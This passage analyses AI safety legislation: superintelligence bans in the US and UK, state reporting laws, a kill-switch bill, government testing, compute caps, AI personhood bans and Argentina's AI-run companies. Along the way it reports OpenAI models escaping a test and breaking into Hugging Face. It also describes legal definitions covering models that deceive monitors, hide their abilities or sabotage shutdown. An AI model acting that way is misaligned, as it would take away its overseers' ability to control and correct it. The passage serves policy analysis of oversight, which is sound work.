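OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman is right, Astra might still not be better than people in most domains, so its legality could depend on whether a ban uses "match" or "exceeds".

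The 23 September release does not mention the earlier summary's rule on systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level, but the release is short and the bill may still contain the rule. If so, the department would have to judge both what Astra does now and what other people could turn it into.

Under the British definition, a prosecutor would have to prove that Astra could get past the police, the armed forces or another authority and seriously damage national security by doing so. Proving that it equals people at law, medicine and mathematics would not be enough. Astra might have a precursor skill, since other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The draft forbids work that makes a model materially better at such a skill, but not merely having or selling the model, so it would mainly restrict Astra's successors. A company would commit no offence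 if it did all the work outside the United Kingdom.

The compute threshold does not depend on a system's abilities. OpenAI could settle from its own records whether Astra is above 10^25 operations. The choice of number makes a large difference. An earlier American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), set its threshold at 10^26 and allowed the responsible cabinet secretary to propose a different definition. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 in about twelve days but would need nearly four months to reach 10^26.

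| Test | Would it cover Astra? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| British definition of superintelligence | Only if Astra could defeat or evade the authorities and seriously damage UK security | A jury in a criminal trial |
| British precursor skills | Not for having a skill, but UK work to improve that skill could be an offence | The Home Secretary describes the skills, experts assess the improvement and a jury gives the verdict |
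| "Match or exceed" human performance | Yes, if Brockman is right about AGI | The new department, then the courts |
| "Exceeds" humans across most domains | Brockman's claim is not enough to show it | The new department, then the courts |
| Ability to destroy or disempower humanity | Only if Astra could carry out such a plan as well as describe it | The new department, then the courts |
| More than 10^25 training operations | Yes, if its training passed that number, whatever it can do | OpenAI's records, which the department could check |

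Defining superintelligence by its effects keeps the law close to the danger but gives companies little warning, whereas a compute threshold is clearer in advance but less closely tied to the danger. ControlAI tries to combine both advantages by defining superintelligence as AI that could defeat the state, and regulating compute and particular skills well before that point. These precursor rules are very important because developers would run into them long before anyone had to decide whether a system met the definition.

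### The conditions for lifting a ban

Neither bill sets out when people might safely build superintelligence. The American ban is permanent, and the British draft has no sunset clause. By contrast, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to another American bill. The statement's supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The guide also quotes an older open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

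Either of the statement's two conditions could be met without the other. Scientists could agree that a system was safe while the public still refused it, perhaps because people did not want machines to outrank them. The public could also want a system that most experts thought would escape control. Because the statement requires both conditions, either group can keep the ban in place.

The statement was a call to action, so it did not need to explain how anyone would measure consensus or public support, but a law would have to. Parliament would have to decide whether 70% of researchers amounted to a broad consensus, which researchers to ask, and whether an opinion poll was enough to show public support or a referendum was needed. A legislature could avoid these questions by passing a permanent ban and repealing it if circumstances changed, which is in effect what Sanders and Sobel propose.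 But researchers would then not know what they had to demonstrate for the ban to be lifted, as they would under a ban with conditions, and future legislators would have to invent a standard.

The British draft could also make it harder to reach a consensus. Researchers would probably want to test methods of control on increasingly capable systems, but the draft has no general exemption for safety research. It would ban work designed to make a system better at a precursor skill, even if the purpose was to learn how to contain the system. Researchers could still study existing models and theory, but it is unclear whether that would convince most scientists. If it didn't, the ban would lose much of the option value that a pause can have.

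### Objections to the drafting

The most serious problem with the British draft is that it defines precursor skills too broadly. "Financial resource acquisition" means the ability to obtain or direct money without human control, in amounts large enough to pay for infrastructure, services or staff. An automated trading system at a bank might fit that description. The draft treats work designed to improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence, so, read literally, it would expose the bank's programmers to life imprisonment for making the system trade better.

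The category of dangerous technology has the same problem. It includes "vehicles" and unmanned systems "capable of causing physical harm", so it could cover AI that designs cars or military drones. The prohibitions also bind the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence would have no automatic exemption.

Regulations could narrow these categories, because the Home Secretary would have to describe each skill before the offences could apply to it. The requirements for proportionate precautions would also help a developer whose work posed little risk, but they apply only to the rules on precautions, not to the offence of intentionally improving a skill. Parliament could fix this by requiring a link between the improvement and a real prospect of superintelligence, or by excluding systems that can do only one job.

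The ban on automated research may be too easy to avoid. An AI system counts as autonomous only if nobody specified or approved its aims and methods before each main stage. A laboratory could therefore let AI do nearly all the work and have an employee approve plans he barely understood. For precursor skills, ControlAI disregarded "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but it did not repeat those words in the clause on automated research.

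The draft also has some faulty cross-references. Clause 20 sets the fine for breaking the rules on precautions, but it refers to clause 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to review the assessment. The offence is in clause 13(9). Clause 6 defines autonomy for the purposes of the wrong subsection, and clause 18 refers to a clause 14(1) that does not exist. Parliament could easily correct these errors, but if they remained, a defendant in a criminal trial could argue that no penalty applied.

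Critics of the American bill also focus on its ban on precursors to superintelligence. The technology writer Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, thinks that no current AI meets the definition of superintelligence, but he finds "precursor" much vaguer. He argues that software that automatically searches for the best training settings is already a weak form of self-improvement, as is a coding agent that writes and runs its own tests. His view is compatible with Del Schlangen's complaint in *Reason* that AI already in use has the forbidden traits, because the ban on precursors might cover a great deal of existing AI even if the ban on superintelligence covers none.

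Ganglani is less convincing when he suggests that a narrow model able to design a pathogen would arguably count as superintelligence. According to Cappelletti's account of the bill, a system must be able to plan and execute humanity's destruction, and a design tool that depends on people to make and release the pathogen cannot do that. Such a tool would fit better under the precursor rule on weapons.

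The sponsors have also been unclear about whether the bill would ban a system with a dangerous ability or require the ability to be removed. Their press release of 3 September listed systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. According to the summary issued the same day, the new agency would instead supervise the removal of that ability, so a company could repair its model rather than lose it.

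Casar answered the charge of overreach by saying that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. But the sponsors do intend to restrict some of today's technology. Casar said that companies had gone from the first ChatGPT to models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" in four years, and his case for the bill rests partly on those models' recent break-ins. Schlangen's objection is therefore partly a disagreement about the bill's aim. It still applies to anyone who tells the public that the bill concerns only a hypothetical future machine.

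Casar rejected voluntary commitments as an alternative, saying that letting companies set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who argued that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the sponsors' fears and praised them for taking superintelligence seriously, but wanted "a more measured approach".

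### The British government's refusal and the bills' prospects

The British government stated its position before the bill existed. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords in November 2025, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" despite considerable uncertainty, and that existing rules already regulated AI. In December the technology minister Kanishka Narayan gave MPs a similar answer, also recorded on Parallel Parliament, and added that the AI Security Institute's role was to gather evidence on the risks.

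That position made a ban unlikely. The government refused to support Sobel's bill in September but was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Ministers could in principle adopt the draft's compute registers or emergency powers without the ban.

Even if the bill fails, Sobel wants it to force ministers to confront the danger. He wrote for PoliticsHome that he has joined more than 125 parliamentarians who back binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Only about 70 asked the prime minister to support the ban, so the larger group shouldn't be counted as 125 votes for it. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, so Sobel's bill has little chance of passing unless the government changes its mind.

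The American bill was still in committee in November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders will then have to reintroduce it. At the launch he and Casar said it should be a top priority if Democrats won the House and Senate, which they have since done. But many Democrats may prefer a weaker law, and President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". If he vetoed the bill, its supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

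## Laws that require testing, approval or a way to shut systems down

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. These laws mostly require companies to publish information, and none of them forbids a company to build such a model. Other proposals would require a working off switch, government tests or proof of safety, and some would limit the computing power that companies can use. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It wants to sell access to the model from February 2027, but nobody knows yet whether the model is dangerous.

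### Reporting and audits

The three state laws place their main duties on large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define these as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operations count includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay below the limit by splitting training into stages. California's SB 53 has the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The company in the example is well over both limits.

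SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and the other two states copied much of it. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. In the framework, the company explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous and what it then does. In New York and Illinois, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident in which it does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

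The company has to publish what it found and keep to its own framework, but it does not have to prove that its model is safe. The state attorney general can sue if it doesn't meet these duties. Holding companies to their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise little. If a company's framework rules out releasing any model that gives expert help with biological weapons, releasing one breaks the law, but a competitor whose framework promises only extra monitoring in that situation could lawfully release the same model. The New York and Illinois laws make vague promises a little harder by banning misleading statements and by requiring a company to publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change. But neither sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

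From January 2027, the company would also have to file in both states a disclosure statement naming its main owners. This somewhat resembles licensing, but the laws do not let officials withhold permission because a model is dangerous.

From January 2028, Illinois will go further than the others by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they keep their promises. No other state requires this, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift towards independent verification. However, the auditor checks only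 compliance, so if the company's framework allows the release of a dangerous model, an honest audit can still produce a clean report. The company also chooses its auditor, who may have a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again. In the example, the first audit would come about a year after the model went on sale.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California allows 15 days. But New York and Illinois count the theft of a model's files, or loss of control of a model, as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably not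 have qualified, unless regulators saw it as deception of that kind. Both states also require summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, normally every three months, which may fill some of the gap.

New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $2 billion. New York originally set the limits at $10 million and $30 million, and reduced them when it brought its law closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

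Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, in effect every major developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. The California legislature's findings, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

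The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. The company's model used thirty times that many. The company would have to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it found, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Those duties resemble the American ones, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power the three American states have not given their officials.

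### Shutting a model down

A government can stop a model in an emergency only if the developer is technically able to shut it down and an official has the legal power to order it. The American AI Kill Switch Act would provide both. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. This duty would apply at all times, however well the model behaved. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to use these abilities only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means any of the following:

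- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the model of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

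The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill itself, the Secretary could act only after an incident, not on a forecast alone, but the incident need not have hurt anyone. Read literally, the bill's definition would cover a model that pursued the wrong goal in a trivial task. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should limit the damage from so broad a definition.

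The bill exempts incidents that occur in red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its flaws, or in other structured testing. This is reasonable, because companies would test less if a bad result could shut down their business. But it is unclear whether the exemption would cover a case like that of OpenAI's models, which broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the models got out. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The drafters may not have considered this, because the text is dated 13 July and OpenAI disclosed the break-in only days before the bill's introduction, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

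Whether the act would cover the company's model depends partly on the price of renting chips. The act would apply to systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, the training run took about 83 million chip-hours, so the model is over the limit if a chip rents for more than about $1.20 an hour. As chips improve, the same computation will cost less, and a model of this size might later fall outside the act without being any safer. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year. If that phrase means the new model alone, the act would not apply in the model's first year on sale. The department would have to update these definitions every year, so it could correct both problems.

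A company without a working shutdown switch would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order would face up to $20 million a day. The company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the petition would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. These rules make sense when a model is causing more harm every hour, but a company that eventually won might have lost its customers by then.

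A switch also works only on copies that the company controls, not on files that other people have downloaded or that the model has copied elsewhere. The bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a developer that only published the files. The bill does not require a company to show beforehand that its switch works, though the department's rules could require regular drills. The department would have to check that the company had carried out an order, but by then a faulty switch would be a disaster.

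The British proposals would create the power to order a shutdown. Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers order data centres in the UK to shut down during an AI emergency, as a last resort, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a separate amendment to the same bill. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, citing the BBC, quotes him calling it a "vital safety net". An order to a data centre could work even if the AI company had no switch or refused to use it. But it could also cut off the data centre's other customers, and it would not stop a model running on servers abroad, for example in Ireland.

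### Government tests before release

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the US Department of Energy test models for dangerous behaviour. A developer would have to join the programme once it started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It would also have to hand over code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on request. It could not release the model without complying, and a breach would cost at least $1 million a day.

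The tests would include attempts to break a model's safeguards by people as skilled as a sophisticated criminal, and the company would receive a formal report on the risks. But the bill sets no pass mark and requires the company only to take part, so the company could release a model even if the report concluded that it was likely to escape control. It is also unclear when a company has finished taking part. If it has to wait for the results, a slow department could delay a release for months without forbidding it, and the bill provides no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025). The blog calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into active regulation.

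Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress detailed recommendations for permanent oversight, including licensing, and update them every year. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. This approach is a sensible response to the evidence dilemma, because the government would act early mainly to learn. The bill defines loss of control even more broadly than the AI Kill Switch Act does, since it includes any deviation from rules set by a system's operators. The breadth does less harm here because the definition only guides what the department measures.

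The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and changing the 10^26 threshold would require a joint resolution. Legisletter's *S. 2938* recorded two cosponsors and no action since September 2025, when the Senate referred the bill to committee. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse in early January unless the current Congress passes it.

The penalties in these laws and bills differ enormously. The table shows the fines if the company broke each of them for thirty days.

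| Breach | Fine | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First violation of the New York or Illinois law | Up to $1 million | Up to 0.05% |
| Breach of the EU rules for general-purpose models | Up to $60 million | Up to 3% |
| No working switch under the AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $60 million | Up to 3% |
| Defying a shutdown order | Up to $600 million | Up to 30% |
| Release without joining the Energy Department's tests | At least $30 million | At least 1.5% |

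The company's revenue is about $167 million a month. If a court imposed only the minimum fine for skipping the tests, the company might pay it rather than run them.

### Proof of safety before sale

An earlier Hawaii bill would have put the burden of proof on the developer. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes the bill's clause on the precautionary principle, which calls for "affirmative proof of safety by artificial intelligence developers" and for regulation of substantial possible risks even where the evidence is speculative. A new state office would have decided whether and when companies could offer new AI tools to consumers. A company whose tests were inconclusive could release its model under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill but not under this one. The Sanders-Casar bill would also require approval before release, but only for the most advanced systems.

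It is hard to say what would count as proof. A drug maker has to show that its medicine treats a particular disease in particular patients, but the company's model would write software, answer medical questions and do thousands of other things, too many for any set of tests to cover. A workable law would have to name the dangers that matter and accept a particular test for each. It would also need a threshold for which systems it covers. According to Reason, the office would have had authority over any new tool that used AI, so the maker of a spelling checker would have needed the same permission as the company.

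Reason objects that the principle requires developers to prove that a product will never harm anyone. That overstates the clause, which also calls for a balance between innovation and public welfare. But a company would struggle to rebut a danger that the state could infer from speculative evidence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, would reverse the burden of proof, treating new algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty" and relying on evidence of actual harm. His rule suits a spelling checker but is much harder to defend for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because the evidence of harm would come only after the pandemic had begun.

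### Limits on computing power

A cap on computing power avoids the problem of proof, because nobody has to judge whether a particular model is safe. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes hard caps on both training and operation. A cap on training limits how powerful a model can become, and a cap on operation limits how fast it can work. Governments would enforce the caps through law and security features in specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. If the training cap were below 3 × 10^26 operations, the company could not lawfully have built its model, whatever evidence of safety it had.

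For systems within the caps, Aguirre would rely partly on strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes even if it took care. This would apply to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, with exemptions to encourage companies to build more limited systems that people can control. Aguirre would also keep a form of prior approval, requiring extensive safety guarantees before anyone develops the most dangerous systems.

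Strict liability gives a company more reason to take precautions than a law that makes victims prove carelessness. Suppose a company worth 100 has a model with a 1% chance of causing damage of 80, and a precaution costing 0.5 would remove the danger. If victims could prove carelessness only one time in four, the company's expected liability would be 0.2, and it would save money by skipping the precaution. Under strict liability the expected liability would be 0.8, so it would save money by taking the precaution. This advantage shrinks once the damage exceeds what the company owns, so Aguirre's plan depends on the caps and the guarantees to prevent extinction.

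In February 2026 an Illinois state senator, Bill Cunningham, proposed moving the law in the opposite direction by limiting developers' liability. Under his bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The state's audit law, which has a similar name, will require much the same documents anyway, so a developer could gain this immunity with very little extra work.

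The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, proposed in March 2026, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the bill's *Section by Section* guide. The ban would cover facilities that develop or run AI at scale. It would also cover any facility that draws more than 20 megawatts at its peak and uses high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, which might include a large weather-forecasting supercomputer. The bill would also ban exports of advanced American chips to countries without comparable protections.

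The company could keep running its present model in existing data centres without any test or approval, so the moratorium would mainly affect its next one. Training a model ten times larger within a year would take about 95,000 chips, which would need 95 megawatts if each used a kilowatt, including cooling. The company would have to find that capacity in existing buildings, so the moratorium would favour rivals that had built large sites before it began.

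Unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal programme, which would end if Congress did nothing, the moratorium would continue until Congress acted. That might force legislators to write an AI law, but the law would have to cover much more than safety. According to the guide, Congress would have to agree on government approval of AI products before release, and also on job losses, the sharing of AI companies' wealth, electricity bills and union labour on building sites. A deadlock over any of these issues, including those unrelated to safety, would keep construction halted.

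## Laws that reserve legal status and decisions for humans

Bans, tests and shutdown powers are worthwhile only if AI might be dangerous, but other laws would reserve legal rights and certain decisions for people even if every AI system were safe. Supporters of these other laws have several reasons, including religious belief and a wish to protect human dignity, but the most practical is that a court needs somebody to hold responsible.

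### Gervais's principles

*Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* (2021), by the Vanderbilt law professor Daniel Gervais, starts from the premise that human law can control only humans. A court can order a machine to stop, but nothing happens unless a person with access to it carries out the order. Fines and prison don't work on a machine either. Gervais quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on jailing a robot that fails to pay: "why would it care?" A machine follows its code, so rules about AI have to bind the people who write, train, sell or use it. Gervais therefore wants legislators to settle what law can achieve, and then what it should aim for, before they draft detailed rules.

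He proposes five normative principles:

1. Every AI system, and every copy of it, should have a kill switch that the system cannot detect or disable.
2. Programmers should build human ethical rules into the code. They or their employers should be liable if they negligently ignored the ethical issues.
3. Ethical rules should also bind the people who train a system, including those who choose its data.
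4. The law should ban AI, or limit its autonomy, wherever the risks clearly outweigh the benefits, and punish people who design, market or use such systems anyway.
5. Where a court cannot fairly hold anyone liable, a compulsory insurance scheme should compensate the victim.

On legal doctrine, he draws three conclusions about liability. The defendant should always be a person, or a company that acts through people. Sometimes the victim will not be able to identify the defendant, or the defendant will be in a country the court can't reach. And sometimes the machine's own choice will come between a person's act and the harm. If a self-driving car's brakes fail and it has to choose whom to hit without instructions, a court may decide that no human legally caused the injury. The fifth principle is for cases like this.

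Engineers may be unable to meet the first principle. Gervais himself cites Nick Bostrom's warning that a capable machine might find its off switch and disable it. The second principle raises the question of whose ethics the code should contain. Gervais thinks a single worldwide ethical code is neither achievable nor desirable. For now, he would ask each programmer to prove that she had consulted a reputable ethical code. Because dozens of these codes exist, a company could pick an undemanding one.

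Gervais also compares three ways to apply the principles across borders. A group of like-minded countries could move fastest, perhaps through trade agreements, but other countries could then only accept or reject the rules. The World Trade Organization once got its very diverse members to accept common rules on intellectual property, but it negotiates less publicly than the United Nations, mostly through trade experts. A UN treaty would also be slow, but it would give poorer countries a say and could cover more than trade. He is more hopeful about the UN than the WTO, but accepts that international bodies have a poor record of responding to new technology.

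### The human-cause test

In *Human Cause* (2023), a book chapter, Gervais applies a similar idea to intellectual property. He argues that copyright in AI output is unsound in legal doctrine and has no good justification, and that courts should look for a human cause of whatever makes a work original. For patents, they would look for a human cause of the inventive step. His position on patents is milder, in that he doubts society needs to grant them for inventions without a human inventor.

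If an illustrator draws a character and uses AI to colour it, she is the cause of the character, so the test should give her copyright in the character. If a company's system writes 10,000 songs and nobody chooses a note, the songs have no human cause and anyone may copy them. A harder case is someone who types a two-line prompt and picks the best of 200 pictures, because a court would have to decide whether choosing a picture is enough to make that person its cause.

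The test forbids nothing, but it makes purely machine-made work less valuable to own. This gives publishers and studios a commercial reason to keep employing people, and also to exaggerate how much a person contributed.

### Refusing AI legal personhood

Legislatures can make almost anything a legal person, and some have done so for lakes and rivers. Gervais accepts this but opposes legal personhood for AI. He argues that the power to grant it is not a reason to do so, and that until machines understand human rules and can be forced to obey them, it makes little sense "to invite them to our table".

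Four American states have barred AI from legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) also lists Tennessee, whose governor signed SB 837 in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2.

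Many of these measures were not originally about AI. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy the definitions in Utah's law and its list of 11 kinds of thing that cannot be persons. According to its official summary, Missouri's *HB 2286* would stop any governmental entity from "granting legal personhood to or recognizing legal personhood in" AI, bodies of water, weather, plants and non-human animals, among others. The Washington bill came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and the bill's sponsor called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda".

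A clause like Missouri's changes little at first, because AI systems have no legal rights or duties today. Its main effect is to stop judges from giving AI systems legal status when they develop American common law through their decisions. Suppose an AI agent runs up debts while trading online, and the creditors can't find whoever set it up. They might ask a judge to treat the agent as a debtor so that they could claim the money it controls. Under such a clause the judge would have to refuse, even if the idea seemed sensible. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June.

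The newer bills are specifically about AI and go further. Under the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, state law would treat AI systems as non-sentient and would not recognise one as a spouse. Similarly, under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, no AI system could be "considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, cited *imago dei*, the doctrine that humans bear the image of God.

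Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, objects that none of these measures has a sunset clause or requires anyone to look at new scientific findings (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). He accepts that no current AI is a strong candidate for consciousness. But in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost suggests that the bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or at least that a body such as the National Academies could trigger a review by reporting that the science had changed.

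Supporters of these bans would give up very little by accepting his proposals. Oklahoma's sponsor wants to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI", and a legislature can do that without ruling on whether software can feel. A personhood ban with an expiry date would protect accident victims just as well until it expired. A state can also repeal a permanent ban, but legislators don't have to reconsider it by any set date.

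According to AI Frontiers, the bans also don't address whether AI agents can run a corporation, which already has legal personhood. Argentina's government wants to allow companies run by AI agents.

### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei's "non-human corporations", which Sanders attacked in *The Atlantic*, are part of a bill that the Argentine government sent to Congress in May 2026 to replace a companies law in force since 1972. The bill defines an automated company as one that carries on its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*. It also creates a decentralised autonomous organisation, which runs on programmed rules, typically recorded on a blockchain. Futurism quotes Milei as saying that "human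 shareholders may participate, but are not required".

The AI would not become a legal person. The company would have the rights, duties and property, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains. But AI agents could make the company's decisions, and according to researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, the original text even allowed them to fill the board.

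The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that, under the draft, even the decentralised form needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed. It also needs a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply.

Milei defended the plan against criticism from the historian Yuval Noah Harari in an official communiqué, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). His main argument is that a company has assets that its victims can claim, so if AI-run companies are riskier than others, the case for giving them a legal form is stronger. He adds that human managers also cheat, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron. Harari had argued that nobody can imprison an AI, and that it would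 do anything to avoid bankruptcy because bankruptcy would be like death for it. Milei answers that an AI with so much at stake would take more care than a human executive to stay within the law, though he admits that "nobody knows for sure".

The argument about assets holds only if the company has enough of them to cover the damage it does. If an automated company owns $100,000 and does $5 million of damage, its victims recover 2% of their losses. Without the company, they might have been able to sue whoever put the AI to work, but limited liability could now protect that person. Compulsory insurance would solve much of this. The bill draws on an academic proposal by the technology executive Emiliano Kargieman, which included insurance, supervisory bodies, an off switch and a committee of humans who would share liability. The bill does not specify these safeguards, according to an expert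 quoted in Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*. Milei's point about bankruptcy also fails if someone can copy a bankrupt company's AI agents into a new company the next day.

Opposition in Argentina has come from business as well as campaigners. Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reports that the country's main industrial association asked the government to withdraw both new forms of company. Specialists told the Senate that courts could not assign liability without an identifiable human behind each important decision. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said her bloc would amend the bill to require responsible humans, but in late September the bill was still in committee.

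Naming a human may not be enough. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Pessarini that it would be hard to prove that person's intent or negligence when an algorithm had made the decision. More than 30 civil groups have therefore asked the Senate to require a person to authorise every significant action beforehand and keep a record of it, if the law allows companies to use AI in their management at all.

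### Decisions kept for people

Several laws already reserve particular decisions for humans. California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions requires a person to take part before an employer dismisses someone, and Europeans have an older right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Gervais's reason for such rules is that they give the law someone to hold to account, even though a human may not decide any better.

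The US defence authorisation act for 2025 also made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy carries no penalty. A stricter 2023 bill, whose sponsors included Ted Lieu, would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

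A tribunal can reinstate a dismissed worker or award her compensation, so the case for having a human decide on dismissals rests mainly on accountability and on what an employer owes to someone whose living it takes away. The rule on nuclear strikes guards against a mistake that nobody can reverse. Even if a machine made fewer errors than an officer, a person might notice that a warning of incoming missiles made no sense, and the delay while people conferred could prevent a war.

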